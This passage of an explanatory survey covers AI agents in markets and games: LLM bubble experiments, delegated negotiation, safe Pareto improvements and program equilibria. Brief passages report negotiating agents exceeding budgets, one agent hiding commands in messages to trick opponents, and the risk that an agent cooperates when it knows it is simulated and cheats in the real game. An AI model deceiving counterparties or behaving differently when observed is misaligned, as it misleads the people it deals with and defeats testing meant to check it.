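| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Gemma | 0% | 58 | 61 | 94% |

Only the two Gemini models and GPT-5 Mini came close to rational expectations, and Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. Five of the twelve models produced bubbles. Most of the other seven models' forecasters still made systematic errors. For example, GPT-4.1's average price was exactly right, but 81% of its forecasters failed the test.

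The models that made bubbles tended to be middling in ability. A weak model extends a trend in a straight line or not at all, a stronger one fits a curve to rising prices, and the strongest work out that the share is worth 60. Saxena and colleagues could test part of this because Qwen3-14B lets users switch its reasoning off. It made bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 without. Reasoning usually made models more consistent in the tests of rational choice, but here it let a model follow a price trend.

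### Mixing the models

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. In single-model markets, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always produced bubbles, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed at or very near the fundamental value, and R1-Llama and Gemma had done neither. About half of the 50 mixed-market runs produced a bubble, even though four of the six models had never produced one in a single-model market. In 12% of runs, the bubble followed a fairly calm first half. The runs differed only in the randomness of the models' answers.

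These bubbles grew this large only because the better models also raised their forecasts. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 655, even with the other four at the cap. To see why they stopped, suppose that five forecasters keep forecasting 200. If the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 171, so it misses by 111 and earns nothing. Its best forecast is about 192. Even a forecaster with the correct value of 60 for the share should therefore forecast more than three times that, because its task is to predict the price.

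In a further experiment, a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini joined a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started at 60 and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini blended the two approaches at first and earned an average of 320 points per period. Gemini-3-Flash tried to infer how the others were forecasting and earned 536, more than the Qwen forecasters. It also made the market less stable, with bubbles taking about 6 periods to form, compared with 9 with GPT-5 Mini. Neither model came near the 1,300 points that a forecaster with rational expectations would have earned by correctly anticipating the others.

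Several of the stronger models recognised the 2008 experiment when Saxena and colleagues asked about it, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the pricing equation, which it had not been given. This probably matters little for the forecasts of 60, because 3 divided by 0.05 is easy to calculate. It matters more for Gemini-3-Flash's profits, because the model had information about the market that its rivals lacked.

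### Why other experiments found different things

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) had reported a more reassuring result. In its markets, 20 copies of a model traded a share over 30 periods. Each period, the share paid 0.4 or 1 with equal probability and cash earned 5%. The experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end, so the share was worth 14 throughout. When the traders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the price typically stayed within 1 of that value, whereas in comparable markets with people the average price was typically about 21 away. The typical gap was 5 for GPT-3.5 and 4 for Grok-2, and one of three markets that mixed six models produced a bubble.

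Forecasts were not always rational, even when prices were good. Most of the GPT-4o traders made errors that were related to their forecasts, so they could have predicted those errors from how optimistic or pessimistic the forecasts were.

Ouyang and Sui used nearly the same market with 14 models and 20 periods, and told the models that the share was always worth 14. Some models kept the price close to that value, and DeepSeek V3 kept it almost exactly there. With GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1, the price was typically off by more than 10. The models also extrapolated from price changes, even though they had been told that the value was constant. After a 10% rise in the price, their forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were 4 to 6 percentage points higher.

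Ouyang and Sui also report that the traders sold winners too early, which economists call the disposition effect. A trader was about 4 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the price was above what it had paid. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because Ouyang and Sui treated the shares that traders started with as bought for 14, which was also the share's value. A trader who had bought no others therefore showed a gain exactly when the price was above that value, which is a good time to sell. A difference of about 3 points remained after they allowed for the traders' own price forecasts, but that adjustment doesn't fully separate a bias from sensible selling.

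In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested AI models for herding, in which traders ignore what they know and copy others. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader got a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Traders acted one after another, and the price moved after each purchase or sale. Four AI models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in one version and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for finance professionals in an earlier experiment.

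Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal rational, but it isn't always the most profitable choice. In the second version, copying others would have been best in more than a third of decisions, and the models never did. They often ignored what earlier trades revealed. In the first version, one trader with a bad signal bought at 15.52 after four sales, reasoning that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100 and so an expected value of 30. But the price already reflected the earlier sales, and combining it with the bad signal gives a value of about 7, so the trader should have sold. Muth's hypothesis and the no-trade theorem both require forecasters to use this kind of information.

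Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from their design:

| | What sets the price | What limits a bubble | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | The average forecast | A cap of 1,000, unknown at first | Five of 15 models made bubbles |
| Henning and colleagues | Traders' orders | A buy-back at 14, known to all | Prices mostly near 14 |
| Ouyang and Sui | Traders' orders | A buy-back at 14, known to all | From almost no error to large bubbles |
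| Hansen and Lee | A formula based on past trades | The formula and a top value of 100 | Little herding |

A known buy-back price gives traders a fixed reference price to reason from, and Hansen and Lee's formula stops optimistic forecasts from feeding directly into the price. Saxena and colleagues' market has neither safeguard and is closer to an ordinary share market in this respect.

Whether bubbles form also depends on the model, and newer models are not always better. OpenAI's o3 produced bubbles in every run, while the older GPT-4.1 produced none. A mixture of models can behave differently from any one of them alone.

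These reasons don't explain everything, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had typical gaps of 0.7 and 0.9 in the markets run by Henning and colleagues, but 4.3 and 5.3 in the very similar markets run by Ouyang and Sui, who told the models the share's value outright. The experiments differed in the number of periods and the wording of the instructions, and either difference might be responsible. Ouyang and Sui showed that wording can matter a great deal. Instructions to ride a bubble made bubbles larger, and instructions to focus on the share's value made them smaller. A bank that tests a trading model under one set of instructions therefore can't assume it will behave the same way under another.

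### When errors stop cancelling out

A market price can be accurate even if most traders are wrong, provided that their errors cancel out. Suppose there are $N$ traders, each with a typical error of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is $\rho$. The typical error of their average forecast is:

$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

If 100 traders' forecasts are each typically wrong by 10 dollars and their errors are uncorrelated, the average forecast is typically wrong by only 1 dollar. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because many of the traders use the same model, the average is typically wrong by about 7.1 dollars. Even with a million traders, it would still be wrong by about 7.07 dollars.

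Saxena and colleagues measured this by splitting forecasters' squared errors into dispersion and common error. If the price is 60 and two forecasters predict 50 and 70, their average is right and all of their error is dispersion. If both predict 70, all of it is common error. Common error was the larger part in most of the single-model markets with bubbles. Even in the market with six different models, it made up 41% of squared error, because the models responded to the same prices. Using models from several suppliers therefore reduces common error but does not eliminate it.

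Traders who know better may not correct a shared error. Suppose that 40% of the forecasters in Saxena and colleagues' market use one model, which always forecasts 70. If the others forecast 60, the price is about 63.8. Their forecasts are then too low, so they should raise them, which raises the price further. Their forecasts match the price only when it reaches about 68.9, more than twice as far from 60 as before. In the crop market, perfect forecasters would reduce the error, because they would expect the glut and plant less. The pension funds' advisers are rewarded only for predicting the price, though, and real investors can sometimes profit by betting that an overpriced share will fall.

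Copies of one model can also fail together in a situation new to all of them. Hansen and Lee at first used white for good signals and blue for bad ones. When they switched to red for good and green for bad, the reverse of the colours' usual meaning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade in every decision. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If everyone in a market had used the older model, they would all have made the wrong trade.

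Sharing a model can be harmless. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at exactly 60, while the market with six different models produced a bubble about half of the time. When all traders use the same model, how well the market works depends on how good that model's forecasts are. If the forecasts are good, the danger is the next update, which could give every trader who uses the model the same new error on the same day.

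## Games in which each player acts through a delegate

When delegates deal with one another, a principal may do better with a delegate whose preferences differ slightly from her own, because the way one delegate behaves changes how the others respond. In the cases discussed so far, such a difference has always hurt the principal.

### Sending a delegate with different aims

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that negotiators can gain by sending someone with different incentives in their place. Hadfield and Koh, summarising later research, write that principals often want a delegate who is less desperate than they are to reach agreement.

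Suppose a car is worth 4,000 dollars to its owner and 6,000 to a buyer. Both use AI agents, which settle on the price halfway between the values they are given. With honest instructions, the price is 5,000 dollars and each side gains 1,000. If only the owner exaggerates, telling her agent that the car is worth 5,600 to her, the price rises to 5,800 and she gains 1,800. But the buyer can do the same. If he tells his agent that the car is worth only 4,400 to him, the agents can't agree on a price, and the owner and buyer lose the 2,000 dollars they could have shared.

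A principal can give an AI agent almost any aims, including indifference to whether talks fail, which is hard to find in a human negotiator. Hadfield and Koh call the choice of aims a "preference selection game" and warn that it could become a race to the bottom, in which principals choose ever tougher agents until few deals are reached.

A tough delegate helps only if the other side believes the principal won't step in. If the buyer expects the owner to overrule her agent and accept 5,000 dollars once talks fail, he can wait. The power to overrule a delegate protects the principal from its mistakes, but it can weaken her position in bargaining.

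In 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied the idea to competing firms. An owner who cares only about profit may still want to pay her manager partly for sales. The manager then produces more than he otherwise would, and a rival who knows this produces less. If the firms compete by setting prices, the owner instead wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival will then raise its prices too.

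### Misreporting to one's own agent

In Fershtman and Judd's model, rivals know how each manager is paid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, showed that a similar advantage exists when neither side knows what the other has told its agent, if the agents learn from experience. Their agents use no-regret learning, which achieves a long-run average payoff at least as high as that of the best fixed action in hindsight. One common method starts by trying every action equally often and then favours those that have done well.

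Each user enters a number into her agent, such as her production cost. The agents then play the same game over and over, each trying to do well according to the number it was given. User $i$'s payoff is the average over all $T$ rounds, calculated from her true number $s_i$:

$$U_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(s_i, a^t)$$

Here $a^t$ lists all the agents' actions in round $t$. The declared numbers don't appear in the formula, but they affect what the agents do. The users therefore play their own game, the meta-game, in which each chooses what to tell her agent.

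Kolumbus and Nisan's main example is a Cournot game, in which two firms sell the same good and each decides how much to produce. If they produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$. Each unit truly costs 1/2 to make. If the firms declare costs of $x_1$ and $x_2$, their agents' average outputs approach the Nash equilibrium for those costs, in which firm 1 produces:

$$q_1 = \frac{1 + x_2 - 2x_1}{3}$$

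Firm 2's output follows the same formula with the two costs swapped. If both firms are honest, each produces (1 + 1/2 − 1)/3 = 1/6. The price is 2/3, so each firm earns 1/6 per unit and 1/36 in total.

Now suppose firm 1 declares a cost of 3/8. Its agent raises output to 1/4, and firm 2's agent learns that its best response is to cut output to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8. Firm 1 earns only 1/8 per unit, but its extra sales raise its profit to 1/32.

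An honest agent could not have achieved this, because when firm 2 produces 1/8, firm 1 would earn even more by producing 3/16 instead of 1/4. An honest agent would learn to cut its output to that level, and firm 2's agent would then expand again. The false cost prevents firm 1's agent from cutting back.

Firm 2 has the same reason to misreport. Only when both declare 2/5 can neither gain by changing its declaration:

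| Declared costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

Both firms earn 28% less profit than if they had both been honest, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while their customers pay less. The owners in Fershtman and Judd's model would reach the same result by basing managers' pay 80% on profit and 20% on sales revenue, because a manager paid this way acts as if each unit cost 2/5. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that in games of this type, misreporting never raises the price in equilibrium, and it raises the firms' profits only if a firm with much lower costs drives its rival out of the market.

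Even a player with a dominant strategy may gain by misreporting. The table adapts another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples to a hotel and a tour operator, with the hotel's payoff listed first.

| | Operator books few rooms | Operator books many rooms |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotel gives good service** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Hotel gives poor service** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Poor service is always better for the hotel, so if the hotel tells its agent its true payoffs, the agent learns to give poor service. The operator's agent learns to book few rooms, and each side gets 2. Suppose the hotel instead tells its agent that good service with few bookings is worth 5 rather than 1. The agents then keep adjusting to each other. On average, the hotel gives good service half of the time and the operator books many rooms three quarters of the time. The hotel's true payoff rises to 3 and the operator's to 2.5.

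In general, a player with a dominant strategy can gain by giving its agent false numbers if the player would do better by publicly committing to some other strategy first and the agent accepts a wide enough range of false numbers. This is possible because a dominant strategy may not be the best way to influence what the other players do. The same problem arises in some auctions where honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

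These results depend on agents meeting many times, as advertising programs do. When someone buys one used bicycle, the seller's agent has no time to learn from what the buyer's agent does.

### Whether the stronger model gets the better deal

In a single negotiation, the choice of model may matter more. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 products, spanning electronics, vehicles and property, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Every model played both roles against every model.

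The researchers estimated what a weak agent costs its user by comparing 39 negotiations that every chosen pair had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. The table shows some of the results.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average price, compared with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower |
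| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower |

The stronger model got the better deal whether it was buying or selling, but a weak model hurt sellers far more than buyers. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect property sales and may not hold for cheaper goods such as headphones.

Weak models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents with generous budgets revealed them when the seller's agent asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Across all the models, the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. A buyer who can afford $1,200 might therefore do better to tell her agent that she has $900, at the risk of losing a deal she would have wanted.

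Better models make fewer of the worst mistakes. In supply-chain negotiations described in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the most basic models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, mid-tier models in 0.6%, and flagship models in none. Fixed rules for exchanging offers may help agents reach agreement. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), with 30 trials per condition for each. Both models always reached agreement under such rules, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation. But an agent that avoids loss-making contracts and always reaches agreement can still get a worse price than a better negotiator would.

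Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegated trading with goods that people owned. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded for them without asking for approval, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In the version of the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

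Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

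The employees hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. They could see the results of all four runs when they answered, whereas an ordinary customer sees only the deal her own agent made and would have even less chance of noticing a poor one. However, the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and people might look harder at a deal with a stranger or a large firm.

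In this experiment, the instructions people gave their delegates affected results less than the model the delegates used. People who told their delegates to bargain hard didn't sell more often or pay less when buying. They also didn't get higher prices when selling, once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found much larger effects when everyone used the same model. They had 253 people write instructions for GPT-4o-mini agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Agents told to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one, while agents told to be dominant got more from the deals they made. The best all-round agent worked out in detail its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted before each negotiation, and it reached agreement 81% of the time. The agent that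 took the most for itself hid commands in its messages to trick opponents into revealing their positions. It left almost the worst impression of any agent, which could lose its owner future business.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's employees expressed a preference about style in an interview of under 10 minutes, while Vaccaro's competitors tested and revised whole strategies. A principal probably gains little by telling her agent to be tough and more by telling it how to prepare.

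Choosing a model is also a meta-game. Suppose Opus costs each side a dollar more per deal than Haiku. By Anthropic's estimates, either side gains more than a dollar by upgrading. If both upgrade, the effects nearly cancel. The price changes by about 23 cents, and the two sides together are 2 dollars worse off. This calculation leaves out any new trades a better model makes possible. People with Opus completed about two more deals each, but they may have taken some of those from people with Haiku.

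### Changing the instructions so that nobody loses

Principals could avoid such losses by agreeing in advance how to instruct their delegates. This is easiest when they agree on what would happen without an agreement. If each expects her own delegate to win, neither will accept a compromise.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, found a way around this disagreement. In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a delegate. A delegate can demand the desert or give it up, and can do either with or without an army. Going without an army is always worse, because an armed neighbour would invade. The delegates will therefore bring armies, which leaves these payoffs:

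| | Country B demands | Country B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country A gives way** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, there is a war. Nobody knows what the delegates will choose, because the game has several equilibria.

Suppose both countries forbid their delegates to bring an army, but tell them to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The delegates face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But a clash without armies is harmless and actually gives each country 1, while the other three outcomes are worth the same as before. The new instructions therefore never leave either country worse off, and both gain whenever the old ones would have led to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. In one equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time,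 so under the old instructions war breaks out one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The false value of −3 is essential because delegates who knew that a clash was harmless would always demand the desert. Each country would then get 1, even if its delegate would otherwise have won the desert and a payoff of 2. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, or it could face an army unarmed.

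The method assumes that delegates never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, since rewording prices or swapping two colours changed some models' choices. A principal could test this by having her delegate play both games many times, although the delegate might behave differently when the stakes are real.

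*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method to games in which every option is reasonable. Suppose two delegates can each dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and each principal gets −9. If only one dares, its principal gets 5 and the other principal gets 1. If both swerve, each principal gets 3. The two payoffs add up to −18 in a crash and 6 in every other outcome.

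The principals agree that their delegates will only write down their choices, and will then always carry out an outcome worth 6 in total. The principals make payments afterward so that each ends up with what the written choices would have given them. If the written choices would have led to a crash, each principal must still end up with −9, so the delegates have as much reason as ever to avoid one. This leaves 24 to give to someone else, and the principals sell the right to receive it before the delegates choose. A buyer who expects a written crash one time in 36 would pay up to 2/3 for this right, and the principals share the money whatever their delegates choose.

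The principals may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of several sizes and found that safe improvements were much more common when principals could pay each other. Payments also tended to make agreeing on an improvement harder, since they can shift the gains to either side.

### Letting a third party influence the choice of agents

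In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator, such as the platform where agents meet, should influence which agents people use. In one of their examples, two firms negotiate a contract, and each chooses an expensive or a cheap model for its agent. Firm 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which wins the firm a larger share.

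| Choice of agents | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Without the mediator, the firms choose cheap models and firm 2 adds the tool, although both would do better with expensive models and no tool. If the mediator bans the tool, they still choose cheap models, and the total rises to 8.47. But the ban leaves firm 2 slightly worse off, so it is not a safe Pareto improvement, and firm 2 would have reason to oppose it.

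A mediator can sometimes improve the outcome of a game by promising payments it never has to make. Suppose two firms' agents must use the same message format to understand each other, but the firms prefer different formats. The mediator picks one format, say plain language, and promises to compensate any firm that chooses it when the other doesn't. If the compensation is large enough, plain language is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. Both firms then choose it, so the mediator owes nothing.

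Madmon and Tennenholtz also used records of bargaining between 13 models to estimate what a mediator might achieve. Restricting both firms to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11%, but only if the mediator also excluded the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, the firms could settle on a worse result than with no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, with discounts if both firms complied, raised the combined payoff by about 30%. The discounts cost about 10% of the original payoff. These estimates assume that the mediator knows how each pair of models performs and that the firms choose their best replies.

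They also assume that the mediator wants to help. A platform that restricts its users to one company's models may be selling those models. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) shows that anyone able to make binding offers can use them to extract money. Suppose a supplier earns 10 by producing a lot, because his customer then buys a lot. An outsider demands a fee of 3 from the supplier and commits, if the supplier refuses, to pay him 2 whenever he produces little. That payment would make producing little the supplier's best choice whatever the customer does. The customer would then buy little, and the supplier would end up with 6, including the payment. He therefore does better to pay the fee and keep 7.

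The threat works only if the supplier foresees all this. In simulations with no-regret agents, Ramírez and colleagues found that play sometimes failed to reach the predicted outcome, and in those cases the outsider would have done better to make no offer.

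## Games between programs that can read or copy each other

The threats that Ramírez and colleagues analysed work only if whoever makes them can't back out. People can arrange this by depositing the promised money with a notary. A program's owner can instead show the other side the code in advance and let it run unchanged.

Programs also differ from human players in that their owners can copy them, other players can run a copy to find out what the program would do, and someone can erase the copy's memory afterwards. Hadfield and Koh ask whether games between such players need their own equilibrium concepts.

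### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other programs' code and then picks an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one.

Suppose Bill and Rose will exchange caps only once, and each submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, give. Otherwise, keep." Both programs give, and each player gets 30 dollars. If Bill submits any other program, Rose's program keeps her cap and he gets at most 10 dollars, so he can't do better by switching. The same holds for Rose. In the ordinary game, Bill gained by keeping his cap whatever Rose did, but here her action depends on which program he submits.

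Two programs that always keep are also an equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The cooperative equilibrium is fragile because two people who write slightly different versions of the program will fail to cooperate (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). If Bill's version has one extra space, both programs keep, and each player gets 10 dollars.

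### Cooperation by proof

A less fragile program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described such a program, FairBot, in 2014. It gives if it can prove that the other program will give, and otherwise keeps. When two FairBots meet, their conditions seem circular, because Rose's program gives only if it can prove that Bill's gives, and Bill's gives only if it can prove that Rose's does.

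A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 resolves this. Suppose a proof system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Löb showed that the system can then prove P itself. Let P be "both programs give". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then there is a proof that Bill's program gives, and another that Rose's does.
2. Rose's program finds the proof about Bill's and gives. Bill's program finds the proof about Rose's and gives. So P is true.
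3. These steps rely only on the two programs' code, so the system can prove that if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P. Both programs find it and give.

Löb's own proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. By checking that proof, the system can also prove that L has one, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. The theorem assumes that if P has a proof, P is true, so P is true. This shows that if L has a proof, P is true, which is what L states. The system has therefore proved L, and since L has a proof, P follows.

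A real program can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when the length of proofs is limited, provided the limit is high enough. A harder problem is that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

### Cooperation by simulation

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead of proving things about it. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it cooperates without running the simulation. Otherwise it copies what the opponent does in the simulation.

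If two such programs meet, Rose's may simulate Bill's, which may simulate Rose's, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs gives without running a simulation, and then every program further up the chain gives too. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the chain is 20 runs long on average.

Against this program, a player who always keeps expects $10 + 30\varepsilon$ dollars, or 11.50 dollars if $\varepsilon$ is 5%, well below the 30 dollars from cooperating. Cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most two thirds, which means the probability of another simulation is at least one third. Bill and Rose needed the same minimum probability of another meeting to cooperate when they met repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues explain that the program in effect plays a repeated game internally, although the caps change hands only once.

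A higher $\varepsilon$ shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit. When $\varepsilon$ is 50%, the chain takes only two runs on average, but a player who always keeps gets an average of 25 dollars.

The table shows what Rose's program does under each approach, with $\varepsilon$ at 5%.

| Bill's program | Rose's checks for a copy | Rose's looks for a proof | Rose's simulates |
|---|---|---|---|
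| Exact copy of Rose's | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Same method, different code | Keeps | Gives | Gives |
| Always gives | Keeps | Gives | Gives |
| Always keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Gives 5% of the time |
| Neural network that would give | Keeps | Probably keeps | Gives |

### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, a result describing the whole range of outcomes that equilibria can support. For programs, an outcome is reachable if the players could produce it by each choosing, or randomising, independently, and if every player $i$ gets a payoff $v_i$ of at least:

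$$v_i \ge \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, s_{-i})$$

The right side is the lowest payoff the others can force on player $i$ through their strategies $s_{-i}$ when she picks her best reply $a_i$. For Bill and Rose it is 10 dollars, because each can always keep their own cap. Programs can therefore sustain 30 dollars each, but also a deal in which Bill always gives and Rose gives half of the time. Bill then expects 15 dollars and Rose 35. He accepts because her program would keep her cap if he submitted anything else.

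Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare code, so its equilibria are as fragile as the first equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues asked how many of the same outcomes programs could reach by simulation instead. Oesterheld's program works poorly with three players because each simulation may start two more. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially.

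Simulating only one opponent, picked at random, avoids the explosion but loses information. Suppose two firms share a road. Each firm can either help maintain it, which is worth 3 to each firm and 3 to a landowner, or neglect it and save 8. If both firms maintain the road, everyone gets 6. A firm that neglects it alone gets 11. The landowner can transfer 3 from that firm to the other, but this still leaves it with 8. Its payoff falls below 6 only if the other firm also stops maintaining the road, which together with the transfer leaves it with 5. So if the landowner's program simulates one firm and finds it neglecting the road, the program can't determine whether that firm is cheating or punishing the other for cheating.

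Cooper and colleagues propose that all the programs read the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below $\varepsilon$ fixes how many earlier rounds each program simulates. Each simulated program gets the list with some opening numbers removed, so it has fewer rounds to simulate, and the process must end. Each program can then respond to the whole simulated history and work out who cheated first. With a shared list, simulation can sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem that gives each player strictly more than the minimum. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation can't always sustain all these outcomes without a shared list, but it can when each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as with the caps and the road.

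Some of the outcomes in the theorem are bad for one player or for outsiders. For example, the two firms that face a price of $1 - q_1 - q_2$ and a unit cost of 1/2 earn 1/36 each in ordinary play. Firm 1 could instead submit a program that produces 1/4 if firm 2's program is "produce nothing" and 1/2 otherwise. If firm 1 produces 1/2, the price can't exceed the unit cost, so firm 2 can't make a profit and may as well produce nothing. Firm 1 then earns the monopoly profit of 1/16 without carrying out its threat.

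Firm 2 could submit the same threat. If both do, each produces 1/2, the price falls to zero and each firm loses 1/4, nine times what it would have earned in ordinary play. The firms could instead submit programs that each produce 1/8 but flood the market if the other deviates. Each firm would then earn 1/32, more than in ordinary play, and their customers would pay 3/4 per unit instead of 2/3.

Some threats cost nothing to carry out. In an example from Ramírez and colleagues, an outsider uses a threat to extract a fee from a supplier, but the customer could make the same threat herself. She gets 10 without the threat, 13 if the supplier pays the fee, and 12 if he refuses, after paying him to produce little, so she gains either way. Ramírez and colleagues expect such schemes to spread more easily on blockchains, where anyone can set up a self-executing contract.

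### Showing a neural network is not explaining it

Most AI agents run on neural networks with hundreds of billions of weights. Even if an owner published every weight, the other side couldn't work out from them what the agent would do. This rules out proofs in most cases, but not the other two approaches. Checking that two files are identical is easy whatever they contain, so two principals who use the same model can cooperate by comparing copies, at least until one supplier updates the model.

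The two sides may not need to exchange weights. Cooper and colleagues note that the "programs" could be the written instructions that people give to language models. If both sides use the same public model, each only has to show the other its instructions. But a model may not follow its instructions reliably, so instructions are a weaker commitment than ordinary code.

Simulation works even when nobody understands the network, but it requires access to a copy. Companies that keep their weights secret would need a trusted third party to run the simulations. The agent must also be unable to tell that it is being simulated, or it could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real game. This condition may be hard to meet, since some models recognised the 2008 bubble experiment when researchers asked about it.

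An agent that is easy to simulate can also hurt its principal. Suppose a seller knows that the most a buyer's agent will pay for a car is between 5,000 and 6,000 dollars. If she can run a copy of the agent in private, she can offer it the midpoint price, see whether it accepts, and repeat with the half of the range that still contains the limit. If the copy answers consistently, ten trials reveal the limit to within a dollar. A principal might therefore want to reveal the part of her agent that makes it keep promises and hide the part that contains her budget.

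### Players whose memory someone can erase

Standard game theory usually assumes that players remember what they have done. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 how much this assumption matters with the example of an absent-minded driver. His motorway route has two exits that look the same. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

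He can't plan to take only the second exit, because he can't tell which one it is. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. But if he drives on with probability $p$ at each exit, he expects:

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at about 1.33, when $p$ is 2/3. He gains by randomising, which someone with a good memory and no opponent never needs to do.

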